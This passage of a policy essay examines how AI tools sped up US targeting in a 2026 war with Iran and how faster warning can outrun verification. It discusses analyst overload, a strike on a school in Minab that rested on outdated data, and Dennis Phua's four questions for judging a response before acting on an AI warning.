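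A boarding would have been a deliberate act based on an error, like retaliation for an attack that never happened. Neither side would have needed autonomous weapons. People would have made every decision, so a promise to keep humans in control would not have prevented the boarding.

### AI and the pace of the Iran war

The Pentagon had been urging its staff to use AI more freely. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Schuler reports that the strategy covers everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. In a memo, the Pentagon promised to give three million military and civilian personnel direct access to leading AI models at every classification level. Hegseth said he would "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

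The Pentagon's principles also require AI systems to be traceable and reliable, and staff to use appropriate judgement. The senators argued that the new strategy treats such requirements as obstacles. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May to bring technology from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, into its classified networks. Massachusetts senator Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that he had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts. Nobody has shown that any of these companies supplied the chatbot in the ship case.

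The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's tools in the opening attack of the war with Iran, within hours of President Trump declaring that the federal government would stop using them. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time and made this pace possible.

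These figures are the best public evidence that AI sped up the fighting, but there is no baseline to compare them with. Military planners prepare many targets before a war begins, and a large air force can hit many of them quickly whether people or AI chose them. The number of strikes on the first day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available.

The strain on the people who check targets is easier to calculate. If each of 1,000 targets takes one analyst half an hour to check, the whole list takes 500 hours, and about 63 analysts would need a full eight-hour shift to finish it. A headquarters with 20 analysts could check fewer than a third of the targets in that time. People can be overloaded even without a short deadline. A commander who has a whole day to make 200 decisions may do worse than one who has ten minutes to make a single decision, because there is less time for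 each.

A strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows that errors can go uncaught before an attack. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not show that the site had become a school. The senators' letter refers to reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on the old data. Old data had also misled the planners of the Belgrade strike, so such a mistake can happen without AI. Members of Congress have asked whether a person had verified the target, which is still unclear.

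In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the retired general Jack Shanahan does not excuse commands that fail to verify their intelligence, but he also says the shortage of targeting staff predates the current software. Targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely fill the posts. AI makes this shortage more dangerous because it can produce targets for a headquarters that has too few people to check them.

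### Acting before understanding

RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary Dennis Phua wrote in June, before CNN's story, gives a more general account of what went wrong. Phua argues that AI can speed up warning much more than understanding, because leaders still have to work out what an opponent intends and consult their allies. They can take precautions before they are sure of the explanation. Each precaution may be sensible, but the opponent sees it and reacts, and leaders may then respond to a reaction they caused. Phua calls this a new pressure on an old kind of instability.

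He proposes four questions to ask about a response before acting on an AI system's warning: whether others can see it, whether it can be reversed, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options before leaders understand the situation. Aircraft sent to watch a ship can be visible, but they can turn back, while boarding the ship is visible and can't be undone. By this test, commanders could reasonably have launched aircraft on a doubtful report, provided that they verified it before the boarding.

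The same technology could also make verification faster, and Phua does not want slower warning systems. A program could compare the manifest with the ship's earlier voyages, look up each item's civilian uses and flag any unsourced claim in the report. This might take minutes, while an analyst would need a day. If someone had run such a check before the report circulated, the aircraft might never have taken off.

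AI makes analysis easier, but it also produces more reports to check. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reports nuclear cargo for one ship in 1,000. An analyst who asks about ten ships will probably get no false alarms, but one who asks about 5,000 will get about five. A second program that caught 90 percent of these errors would usually leave none or one. If it used the same data and repeated half of the first program's mistakes, two or three would get through, and officers would trust them more because they had passed a check. A person who reads the original manifest is slower but less likely to repeat the chatbot's mistake.

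Faster checking also helps a state catch errors only in its own reports. Schuler notes that Anthropic had recently stopped an Iran-linked user from using its Claude models to compile targeting material on American naval forces. If a chatbot had misidentified an American ship for an Iranian commander, no one in Washington could have caught the error in the report.
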